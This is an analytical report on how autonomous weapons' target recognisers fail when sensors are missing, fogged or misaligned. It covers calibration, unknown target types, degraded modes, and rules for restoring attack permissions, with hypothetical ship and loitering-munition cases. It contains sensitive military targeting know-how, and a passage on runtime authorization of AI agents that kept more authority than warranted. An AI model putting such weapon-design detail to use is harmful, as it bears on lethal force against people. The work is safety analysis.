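Early fusion combines the raw data before recognition begins. For example, software can attach a measured distance to each camera pixel. This preserves faint details that are informative only in combination, but the sensors must be aligned. At two kilometres, a misalignment of half a degree shifts the measurements sideways by about 17 metres, enough to give a lorry the distance of the trees beside it. If the camera fails, the software must still supply pixel values to the network. Zeros are a common choice, but zero is also the value of a black pixel, so the network may process the missing image as a night scene.

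In midway fusion, each sensor has its own first stage that extracts features, and a shared network recognises objects from the combined features. When a sensor is lost, its share of those features is empty. Unless the shared network was trained on such cases, its response to the remaining features is unpredictable.

Late fusion gives each sensor a complete recogniser and combines their answers, so the software can simply leave out a dead sensor. But it misses an object too faint for either recogniser alone, even if the combined data would have revealed it. One overconfident recogniser can also outweigh the other. Suppose tanks and buses are equally common, the radar recogniser gives "tank" a probability of 30%, and mud on the lens leads the camera recogniser to give it 99%. If the software treats the two as independent, it multiplies the odds, 0.43 × 99, and gets about 42 to 1, or 98%, almost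 entirely because of the muddy lens.

### Experiments with missing and damaged sensors

Most public experiments come from automated driving, and many combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar measures distance better than a camera does but, as *SARFusion (2026)* notes, returns few points from distant objects.

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, tested three midway-fusion designs on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. The first, BEVFusion, joins camera and lidar features on an overhead map. Its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects with few false alarms, was 0.669 with both sensors, 0.564 with lidar alone and 0.011 with cameras alone. The cameras were undamaged in the camera-only test, but the shared network depended so heavily on lidar features that it found almost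 nothing without them.

Their own design, SB-BEVFusion, averages the two sets of features when both sensors are available. When one sensor is missing, it passes on the other's features unchanged. They trained it on a shuffled mixture of data from both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone. The table also includes UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors. The table's figures are nuScenes detection scores, which combine average precision with the accuracy of details such as position, size and speed.

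| Condition | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, undamaged | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| Lidar only | 0.536 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| Cameras only | 0.107 | 0.424 | 0.244 |
| Severe camera fog | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.357 |
| Severe misalignment between sensors | 0.424 | 0.449 | 0.441 |
| Severe time difference between sensors | 0.468 | 0.465 | 0.471 |
| Severe loss of lidar beams | 0.305 | 0.398 | 0.319 |

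Training with missing inputs helped a great deal when an input was missing. With lidar alone, SB-BEVFusion did almost as well as with both sensors. The training helped much less when an input was damaged. In severe fog, SB-BEVFusion scored 0.357, compared with 0.345 for ordinary BEVFusion.

A damaged camera also appears to be worse than none. SB-BEVFusion scored 0.357 with fogged cameras and 0.696 with no cameras, so disconnecting the fogged cameras might have nearly doubled the score. The comparison is uncertain because the simulated fog may also have affected the lidar, although the results table labels it camera fog. The scores for misaligned sensors suggest the same conclusion but are uncertain for the same reason.

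SB-BEVFusion uses its single-sensor path only if the software records the other sensor as missing. A fogged camera keeps sending pictures, so the software counts it as available. The network therefore needs the fault checks described earlier, and the software must be allowed to disconnect a sensor that is still producing data.

Other methods are meant to reduce a bad sensor's influence without disconnecting it. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection (2025)* introduces ReliFusion, which adjusts how much each sensor contributes. One test narrowed the lidar's field of view and another deleted half the laser points on objects. In the published examples, ReliFusion used the cameras to find objects that BEVFusion missed. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion (2025)* found BEVFusion robust when the cameras were blocked and the lidar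 was clean, which fits its dependence on lidar.

Adjusting each sensor's contribution requires a good estimate of how badly the sensor is degraded. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets (2025)* gives the example of a car passing a power transformer, whose interference makes the radar send wrong data. The paper tries to estimate degradation from the data itself, which its authors believe is new for this kind of camera and radar data.

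### Accuracy kept up by guessing

A recogniser can lose most of its information about an object and still score fairly well by naming the most common type. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. They used six networks that other groups had already trained on satellite or radar images. For each network, they trained a small final stage on one radar satellite's images to sort ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels, then tested it on images from another. The first satellite's images showed details down to about 20 metres, and the second's down to about 1.5 metres.

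One recogniser was right 64.5% of the time on the new pictures. It labelled 99.8% of the cargo ships correctly and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Cargo ships made up 1,693 of the 2,626 pictures, or 64.5%, so a program that labelled every picture "cargo" would have scored the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each type, reveals the failure. It was only 33.3%, the same as guessing among three types.

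In a weapon, the same effect could make a serious failure look mild. Suppose a test range holds 90 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, and a recogniser with a clean lens correctly labels 95% of each. Mud then covers the lens, and the program labels everything "military". Its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, which an engineer might accept as graceful degradation. But it now mislabels all ten civilian vehicles in each test, up from an average of one every two tests. If the mud had stopped the program from producing any labels, the crew would have noticed within seconds and no civilian vehicle would have been labelled a target.

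The background can have the same effect as a common type. If a smear hides a vehicle but not the trench next to it, and vehicles beside trenches were nearly always military in the training pictures, the label may come from the trench. If the system also takes account of the location separately, it counts that evidence twice. Engineers can check for this by covering the vehicle in test pictures. If the label and score hardly change, they depended little on the vehicle.

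### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the objects it scores at 90% are of the type it names. Calibration is different from accuracy. If a tenth of all vehicles are buses, a program that gives every vehicle a 10% chance of being a bus is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish buses from other vehicles.

To measure calibration, engineers group detections by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of detections that are correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 detections have an average score of 90% but only 70 are correct, while another 300 have an average score of 60% and 180 are correct. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 5 points. The error is small even though the scores most likely to lead to an attack are 20 points too high on average.

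Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured this error for a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes and on a copy of it damaged by ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. They also tried to correct the detectors' scores. One method, isotonic regression, uses separate undamaged data to fit a curve that converts each raw score into the success rate observed for such scores. The corrected figures below use a separate curve for each type of object.

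| Detector and scores | Error on undamaged data (points) | Error on damaged data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raw | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Camera, corrected | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Lidar, raw | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Lidar, corrected | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The correction still helped after the damage, but the remaining error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the corrected scores on damaged data as close to the uncorrected ones. That is fair for the camera detector with one curve for every type, which left an error of 12.0 points, but it understates how much the separate curves helped.

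They then made the correction depend on how closely an object's features resembled those of correctly detected objects in training. On damaged data this reduced the error only slightly further, to 7.2 points for the camera and 6.9 for the lidar. It helped more when they trained and corrected the camera detector on Boston scenes and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 points to 3.6. Unfamiliar streets may be easier to correct for than damaged pictures, though one pair of cities is weak evidence. All these figures average over detections with a wide range of scores, so they can't be used to tell how often a detection scored at 98% is right, and the battery's attack threshold depends on that.

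Damaged input can make a network more confident in a wrong label, as well as less confident in the right one. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification (2025)* attributes this overconfidence to fine detail in images. Networks often use such detail as a shortcut to the right label, but changes in weather, light or sensor alter it more than they alter the overall shape. The paper's remedy is to filter out fine detail during training. That may work for telling buses from cars, but a weapon may need the detail to distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry carrying pipes.

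A method that behaves better on damaged data can perform worse on good data. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* added simulated cloud to overhead images and compared final stages, which turn a network's features into scores, across 16 networks. A stage based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can become less certain far from its training examples, was the least overconfident under cloud, but it was worse calibrated than the simpler stages on clear images. The designer therefore has to decide which condition matters more, or change the final stage when the weather changes.

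Even with a perfect sensor, a recogniser's confidence scores become miscalibrated if the mix of objects changes. Suppose half the vehicles in a test set are rocket launchers, and 90% of the vehicles that the recogniser scores as 90% likely to be launchers really are. In an area where only one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, that share falls to about 16% by Bayes' rule. Software can correct the score if someone supplies a realistic base rate. Otherwise, the screen will still show 90%.

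### Object types missing from training

An open-set test includes objects of types that were absent from the recogniser's training data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition (2025)*, which covers drone radio signals, defines the goal as naming the known types correctly and labelling everything else "unknown". *ATRNet-STAR (2025)* calls open-world recognition of radar targets unresolved and reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in SAR images still use MSTAR, a dataset from the 1990s. Good results on MSTAR are weak evidence of how well a recogniser will handle a vehicle that entered service last year.

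In an open-set test, Awais and colleagues left one of their ship types out of training, then checked whether the recogniser was less certain about that type than about the two it knew. One measure of uncertainty was 100% minus the highest share. Another was the distance between a ship's features and the average features of the nearest known type. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen unknown ship had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen known one, with 50% being no better than guessing.

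| Satellite pictures | Unknown type | Uncertainty from the highest share | Uncertainty from the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer (1.5 m) | Cargo | 63% | 60% |
| Finer (1.5 m) | Fishing | 42% | 66% |
| Finer (1.5 m) | Tanker | 43% | 88% |
| Coarser (20 m) | Cargo | 46% | 58% |
| Coarser (20 m) | Fishing | 75% | 83% |
| Coarser (20 m) | Tanker | 58% | 48% |

Three of the figures in the third column are below 50%, so in those cases the recogniser tended to assign higher confidence to ships of types absent from its training than to ships of types it had been trained on. The distance measure did better overall but was useless for tankers in the coarser pictures. Each figure is also the best result from the six networks, selected after the test. An engineer fielding a system must choose a network beforehand, without knowing which unknown types will appear, and should expect worse results.

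A third measure was how much the answers varied when each classification was repeated ten times with random parts of the final stage switched off. It scored between 49% and 52% in every case. Only the small final stage changed between repetitions, so varying more of the network might have given better results.

A recogniser that identifies known types well may still be poor at detecting unknown ones. When cargo ships were left out of training on the higher-resolution images, the best network averaged 93% on the two remaining types, but no measure detected the cargo ships with more than 63% success. A distance test works when the unknown type looks different from the known ones. A civilian lorry that resembles a missile launcher is likely to have similar features, so the test may miss the confusion that matters most.

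Even the method with the best result in the table would produce many false warnings. If both groups of uncertainty scores follow bell curves of equal width, 88% corresponds to a test that flags about 80% of unknown objects and 20% of known ones. Among 1,000 objects of which 20 are unknown, the test flags 16 of the unknown objects and misses four. It also flags 196 known objects, so only one flag in 13 is correct.

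### How far evidence from cars applies

The failure mechanisms found in driving research should also apply to weapons. A network trained on two sensors can fail when only one works, a slight misalignment can do as much damage as fog, and confidence scores can stay high when images are poor. The numbers from that research don't apply, because many weapons have no lidar, a drone may carry only one camera, and targets may be kilometres away and occupy a few pixels.

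Public crash reports for self-driving cars provide failure data of a kind that militaries rarely release. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorts California self-driving car crashes from 2023 into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and the vehicle behind hit it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% involved missed objects and 7% involved bad planning. Shadows or low sun may explain some of the false detections, but the cause is unknown. Engineers had not anticipated the two largest groups before the cars were on public roads.

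Attacking a doubtful shape is dangerous, whereas braking for one is usually the cautious choice for a car, even if it sometimes causes a collision. A detector tuned for cars to miss as few objects as possible is therefore a poor starting point for a weapon that must avoid false targets.

Cummings also describes a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath it. Its accelerometers registered a collision just after a camera had detected her, but no sensor covered the space beneath the car. The car then drove to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Its software had treated the loss of sensor data about her as evidence that she was no longer there. A weapon could make the same mistake about a civilian who walks behind a wall.

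The largest difference from automated driving is that enemies deceive sensors on purpose. An Economist article excerpted in Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* notes that pedestrians have no reason to fool a car, while soldiers work hard to blend into foliage. It adds that a weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that military systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in development, and that war makes all four qualities hard to achieve. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between development and use. Examples are, respectively,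 a missing lidar, a fogged camera, a spoofed position and a new radar satellite.

Holland Michel's "known unknowns" are failures that are certain to happen but that nobody can predict individually. UNIDIR's announcement of the study (2021) quoted him as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The experiments above support only part of that, because engineers can foresee that a lens will get dirty and measure the effect. But they can't list every combination of dirt, light, background and vehicle. Holland Michel says one speck of dust in a particular light might be enough to make a system classify a civilian object as a military one.

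Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration in which a company executive said that a targeting program could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video showed a tree and a person walking through a car park marked as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for an error like this once they know about it. The article contrasts it with an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for people, which might never appear in testing.

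This makes it hard to assign responsibility. It may be unfair to blame a commander for a failure that nobody could have specifically anticipated, but as Spazian and colleagues observe, knowing that all such systems fail is itself a reason to anticipate harm. As with a failed camera, a commander can at least ask before activation what the program does with pictures outside its tested conditions.

Some gaps in the data are permanent features of a sensor. For example, training can't restore the colour missing from an infrared picture. In a later Just Security article, Holland Michel argues that users need to know about such gaps.

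### Separate models and abstention

A designer can build a separate model for each set of working sensors instead of training one network to cope with missing inputs. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so two sensors need three models and five need 31, each with its own training, testing and calibration. The software also has to choose the right model, which again depends on detecting the fault.

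The driving results give some support for this approach. The camera-only detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues used reached a mean average precision of 0.38 on part of the nuScenes validation data. With cameras alone, UniBEV reached 0.35, SB-BEVFusion 0.20 and BEVFusion 0.01. But their lidar detector reached only 0.55, against 0.64 for SB-BEVFusion with lidar alone. These comparisons are rough because the detectors differ in other ways. They suggest a backup camera model could be worth adding, while a shared network may be enough when lidar, the stronger sensor, survives.

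The simplest remedy to program is to have the classifier abstain whenever its highest class score is below a threshold, such as 95%. But this depends on the scores being right, which is least likely when the input is damaged. Suppose that with a clean lens, 60 of 100 vehicles pass the threshold and 97% of those labels are correct, so about two are wrong. With mud on the lens, 40 pass and only 80% of those labels are correct, so eight are wrong, about four times as many even though the program abstains more often.

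Raising the floor would help if engineers had measured how often high scores are right with that kind of mud. For damage they haven't tested, it is safer for the software to abstain whenever the input fails its health check, whatever the score. The software can also abstain when an object's features are far from those in training. Awais and colleagues found that this distance was little help in catching mistakes between known types, so it can't replace the floor. A good decoy in a clear picture would still pass all three tests, because its features resemble those of a real target and the camera is working.

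## Choosing what the system may still do and when permissions return

A weapon has to do something when its classifier abstains, because a drone keeps burning fuel and an incoming missile keeps approaching. Designers prepare for this by defining degraded modes, which are states with fewer permissions that the software enters when a required input fails. A permission is an action the software may take without fresh human input. For each input in the battery's table of requirements, the designer has to decide which permissions end when that input fails and what must happen before they return.

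### Options after a failure

A designer can combine the options below. For example, a drone might hold fire while it keeps tracking a vehicle and requests instructions from its operator.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main drawback | If the data link has failed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Prevents an attack based on bad data | A real attacker may strike | Still works |
| Ask a human | A person may have information that the software lacks | Takes time and invites hasty approval | Works only if the person is on the spot or has another connection |
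| Accept fewer target types | Keeps the attacks that the remaining sensors can support | The classifier may be affected too | Works with a list stored in advance |
| Shrink the area | Keeps attacks away from civilians and friendly troops | Needs a known limit on the position error | Works, but the area must keep shrinking as errors grow |
| Keep tracking without attacking | Preserves information for a later decision | Radar transmissions reveal where the weapon is | Works, but no other unit receives the tracks |
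| Withdraw | Takes the weapon away from people it might harm | Needs fuel and navigation, and leaves a gap in the defence | Works with a stored route |
| Self-deactivate | Ends the risk of a mistaken attack | Permanent, and a drone still has to come down somewhere | Works, and may be the only way to end the mission |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists similar recovery actions, from a brief course correction to a permanent shutdown. In its example, conventional software carries out these actions, because engineers have established methods for checking such software. That is a good reason to write a weapon's degraded modes as explicit rules and keep them separate from the learned recogniser.

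Accepting fewer target types and shrinking the area both tighten limits that autonomous weapons often have already. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains that the US military has restricted such weapons to target types in a stored library and limited the size and duration of their searches. (Work was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017.)

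These limits weren't enough for LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon meant to find hidden missile launchers. It could fly about 110 km and then search some 160 square kilometres. Its tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or on longer missions. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

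A person asked to decide needs time to think, as well as evidence that the software lacks. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to read a warning but is hardly enough to consult another source.

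If the radio link fails, the request never arrives. Some drones in Ukraine avoid this by trailing an optical fibre back to the operator, and *Speed and Risk* (2026) notes that radio jamming cannot affect them. But the fibre limits their range and can break. Whatever the connection, the software should treat an unanswered request as a refusal, because it can't distinguish an operator who is still deciding from one who never received the request.

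### A ship under missile attack

A hypothetical warship has a radar, a camera, an IFF interrogator, and satellite navigation with an inertial backup. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that match its criteria unless an operator stops it. A missile flying just above the waves comes into the radar's view at 20 km. At 300 metres per second, it arrives in 67 seconds. If the ship must launch an interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew has about 47 seconds to decide. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, the crew has about two seconds.

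Losing satellite navigation does little harm to this defence, because the radar measures where the missile is relative to the ship. But the ship needs its own position to place civilian air routes on the display and to match its tracks with those of other ships. The software should stop using the routes and the matched tracks as evidence until the crew has fixed the ship's position another way, such as by comparing the radar picture with a charted coastline.

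Without the camera, the system loses the second source that normally confirms what the radar has found. The software could then limit automatic fire to objects that are very low, very fast and heading for the ship, and leave everything else to the operator. These limits would have ruled out automatic fire on Tornado ZG710, which was flying at about 5,500 metres.

Losing IFF matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Missiles carry no transponders, so the ship used IFF to protect its own helicopters and returning jets. The requirement that targets be low and fast protects most of these aircraft, although a jet in trouble might briefly meet it. Work notes that Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system can return quickly from automatic operation to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. The invented ship has time to return to human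 control against the slower missile but not against the faster one.

If all three inputs fail, the ship has only its radar. It can't outrun a missile, so it must either fire automatically on the narrow criterion or accept that some missiles will get through. A failed data link cuts off the other ships' tracks and any list of civilian flights, but it doesn't remove human control, because the operators are on board.

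### A loitering munition near a village

A hypothetical loitering munition searches for rocket launchers inside a circle with a 5 km radius. A village lies 1 km outside the circle. The munition has a camera, satellite and inertial navigation, and a data link to an operator who approves each attack. It can also identify friendly vehicles by querying the radio beacons they carry.

If satellite navigation fails, the munition depends on its inertial unit. With the error of ½bt² from the earlier example, its position is wrong by 1 km after seven and a half minutes, so a target that appears to be inside the circle could be in the village. The software can allow for this by reducing the radius of the circle by the current error:

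| Time since the last good position | Position error | Remaining radius | Remaining area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 4.55 km | 83% |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 3.2 km | 41% |
| 17 minutes | 5 km | 0 | 0 |

Recognising a surveyed landmark with the camera would reset the error. But the method does not protect against undetected spoofing, because the software would never start to shrink the circle.

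If the camera fails, the munition can't verify a target, and its permission to attack should end at once. It can still navigate, relay messages and return. The Harpy would be less affected, because it finds its targets by their radar transmissions.

If the beacon interrogator fails, the munition no longer has a safeguard for friendly troops, so it can continue only in areas where commanders know there are no friendly vehicles. The failure doesn't change the protection of civilians, because they never had beacons. If the camera fails instead, a working interrogator would still protect friendly troops, but nothing would protect the villagers.

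If the data link fails, the operator can't approve or cancel an attack. Near a village, the munition should hold fire and wait for the link to return, but its fuel limits how long it can wait. If it has 40 minutes of fuel and needs 15 to get home, it can wait for 25 minutes, provided it can still navigate. If satellite navigation has failed as well, the inertial error after 25 minutes is about 11 km, so the munition has to leave much earlier, while its position estimate is still accurate enough to follow a safe route. If it is to land and deactivate itself instead, it also has to do so early, because a large position error could bring it down in a village rather than in the empty field that planners chose.

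| Failed input | Warship | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Keep automatic defence, but don't use air routes or other ships' tracks as evidence | Shrink the search area, and stop attacking when none is left |
| Camera | Automatic fire only at very low, fast, approaching objects | No attacks |
| IFF or beacons | The same narrow rule, with operator control where time allows | Attack only where there are no friendly vehicles |
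| All three | The same narrow rule, using radar alone | No attacks, and an early return or deactivation |
| All three and the data link | The same, because the operators are on board | The same, following stored instructions |

### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

Automated cars have a standard fallback called the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The right way to stop depends on the fault. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

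The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to rank possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane to a shoulder, a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* likewise argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of degradation. The seven options for a weapon could form a similar hierarchy for each mission, and the software would choose the least restrictive option its remaining inputs can support.

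Stopping has itself caused harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes at the same time and couldn't be moved, blocking one neighbourhood's narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a stationary automated vehicle reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle hasn't analysed its surroundings.

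Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that "minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be unacceptable. A car stopped in a motorway lane may be in danger whether it stays or moves. They suggest that a car shouldn't drive in places where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving there. Under the same rule, the loitering munition couldn't be launched unless it had somewhere safe to go after losing both its navigation and its link.

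The comparison is less useful for the ship. Stopping a car removes the main source of danger, its own motion, and most other drivers will try to avoid it. But if a ship holds fire, the missile keeps approaching, and only the danger from the ship's own weapons is gone. At Dhahran, 28 soldiers died when a Patriot battery did not launch at an incoming missile.

As a rough calculation, suppose that, based on radar alone, there is a 97% chance that the object is a missile, which would kill 50 sailors on average, and a 3% chance that it is a friendly aircraft with two people on board. Holding fire would then lead to an average of 48.5 deaths, and firing to 0.06. The result depends on the 97%, which is plausible only for an object that moves very differently from an aircraft. The munition, by contrast, is not under attack and can usually wait. If it holds fire, a launcher might fire later, but other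 weapons may be able to prevent that.

### Hysteresis and the delay before recovery

An input that has failed may recover and fail again within seconds. Suppose interference clears for one second in every ten. If the software restores a permission as soon as the input looks good, then six times a minute the weapon regains permission to attack for one second. A rule that requires 20 clean seconds in a row never restores permission during this interference, but it also delays permission by 20 seconds after the interference ends for good.

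The general technique, hysteresis, uses different thresholds for leaving a state and re-entering it. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C to avoid switching constantly around 20°C. The munition could lose permission to attack when its position error exceeds 300 metres and regain it only when the error falls below 150 metres. If the error fluctuated between 280 and 320 metres, a single threshold at 300 would switch permission on and off repeatedly, but the two thresholds would keep it off after the first loss.

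A 20-second delay matters little for a munition that can wait 25 minutes. But in that time, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 km of the 20 km to the ship. The ship may need a shorter delay, or a permission for narrow self-defence that does not depend on the failed input.

A longer delay also makes the rule more sensitive to ordinary noise. If a usable but noisy sensor has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing each check, and the software runs one check a second, the sensor takes an average of 72 seconds to pass 20 checks in a row and more than 90 minutes to pass 60. A designer who triples the required time as a precaution may therefore prevent the permission from returning during the mission.

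Withdrawing permission after every failed check also causes unnecessary interruptions. With the 1% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a healthy sensor passes 20 checks in a row only 0.99²⁰ of the time, or 82%. The weapon would lack the permission for the other 18% of its time in service although nothing was wrong. The software should therefore wait for a reliable sign of a fault, such as three failed checks in a row, and then withdraw permission immediately. After a single failed check, it could still pause an attack for a second and check again.

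### Oktenli's proposal

In August 2026, the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, published a proposal by Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, for restoring permissions. He begins with a munition that has correctly lost permission to attack after its link, navigation and sensors degraded. It then receives a clean position update, or its link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, one good reading may be enough to restore all its permissions.

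Oktenli proposes that designers list in advance the evidence each type of action needs, much like the battery's table. When a mandatory condition fails, permission for that action should end immediately. It should return only after the evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these has occurred, depending on the mission. He sets no universal delay, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition operating near civilians.

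The proposal also ties each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. For example, if the munition loses sight of a launcher behind trees, its permission to attack shouldn't apply to a vehicle that appears on the far side. Oktenli says changes to the navigation solution, the software model or the policy settings should also prevent an old permission from carrying over.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) makes a related argument about software agents. It presents a theorem that if the relevant conditions keep changing, a system that doesn't recompute its authority at the moment it acts will eventually act on authority that is no longer valid. The proof does little more than restate the problem, but the paper's proposed response is practical. The system halts if a required condition can't be established, and it reduces the scope of its actions if only part of its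 authority remains valid.

Applied too literally, this rule would stop a weapon from ever firing, because each new radar echo changes the track and would cancel the permission based on the previous one. The designer has to distinguish routine updates from changes that matter, such as a gap in the track or a new software version. After a routine update, the software can simply repeat the checks, as the battery does just before launch.

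The proposal doesn't appear to have been tried on a real weapon. Oktenli argues that it is compatible with Directive 3000.09, but the article gives only his own views and reports no trial. His self-published *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) describes a related program that calculates a recovery score from five kinds of evidence, including sensor condition, operator confirmation and time since the lockout, and then restores permissions in four phases. The program has completed more than 27,000 simulated trials, but its description lists tests with real hardware as future work.

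Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule for AI agents in simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. The simulated agent had six possible levels of authority and a readiness score that combined measures of trust, stability and risk. Under the asymmetric rule, if the score fell by more than 0.10 in a single step, the agent's authority dropped immediately to the level that the score supported. Its authority rose by one level only after three consecutive scores that were high enough. The symmetric comparison rule required three consecutive scores for a change in either direction.

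Each rule went through the same 100 simulated runs, in which conditions worsened for 20 time steps. The table gives the average number of those steps during which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

| How quickly conditions worsened | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule | Authority never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
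| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

The asymmetric rule worked very well for sudden failures but was almost useless for gradual ones. When conditions worsened over 10 or 20 steps, it never reduced the agent's authority, because no single drop in the score was large enough. It would miss the navigation receiver in the earlier example, which drifted by two metres a second. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score has fallen, but they didn't test it.

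This weakness does not necessarily affect Oktenli's proposal, which removes a permission when a required condition fails, however slowly that happens. But it would affect a design that implements "at once" as a reaction to sudden change. The simulation also shows that a rule for restoring permissions can be too lenient even when it acts slowly. In the runs with a sudden failure, the agent's authority first rose again about 11 steps after recovery began, yet more than half of the increases occurred while the trust measure was still below 0.60. These figures can't be used to set a delay for a weapon, because the simulated agent did no real work and its levels of authority weren't tied to specific actions.

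Rules for automated cars are stricter about the cause of a failure. Kröger and Brettin report that under EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. An ISO standard always requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes operation. Twenty clean seconds show that the interference has stopped for now, but not why, since the jammer may have broken down or its operator may be waiting.

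Requiring a person to restore permission to attack is easy on the ship, where the operators are on board. Under the same rule, if the munition lost permission along with its data link, it could not regain permission until the link returned. That restriction seems right near a village. But Kröger and Brettin warn that a remote operator is likely to make errors, because the operator depends largely on data from the stranded vehicle itself and has to understand a complicated situation at short notice.

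### Could an enemy win sanctuary by jamming?

If interference makes weapons stop attacking, an enemy has a reason to jam constantly for protection. Oktenli acknowledges this objection but answers that an enemy is already attacking sensors and communications, and that leaving permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Designers should instead plan a minimum set of useful functions for each degraded mode. Depending on the mode, a munition may still observe, keep a track, relay data or return, or attack only target types that several working sensors can confirm.

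This answers only part of the objection. An enemy still benefits if its rocket launcher is watched but not attacked. Suppose jamming covers ten occasions on which the munition would otherwise attack, and that with degraded sensors it would hit seven launchers and three civilian lorries. Withdrawing permission to attack spares all ten vehicles. The enemy keeps seven launchers, but attacking them would also have destroyed three lorries and killed everyone in them. The law's rules on doubt point towards holding fire, and a commander can still attack the launchers by other means.

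Whether withdrawing permission reduces harm depends largely on what the commander uses instead. Some researchers argue that requiring real-time human supervision of every weapon could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons, which might cause more harm to civilians. The same could happen if strict degraded modes make a munition unusable and a commander turns to unguided artillery. A fibre-optic drone would be a better substitute, at least within its range. The argument for withdrawing permission is therefore strongest where a more reliable weapon is available or the attack on the launcher can wait.

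A commentary in War on the Rocks also cites jamming of satellite navigation, along with a shortage of human operators, as a reason to give weapons more autonomy through AI. Onboard sensors can help a weapon navigate without satellites. But operating without a radio link doesn't improve the picture from a damaged camera, and a weapon that has lost both the link and a usable picture still lacks the evidence it needs to attack.

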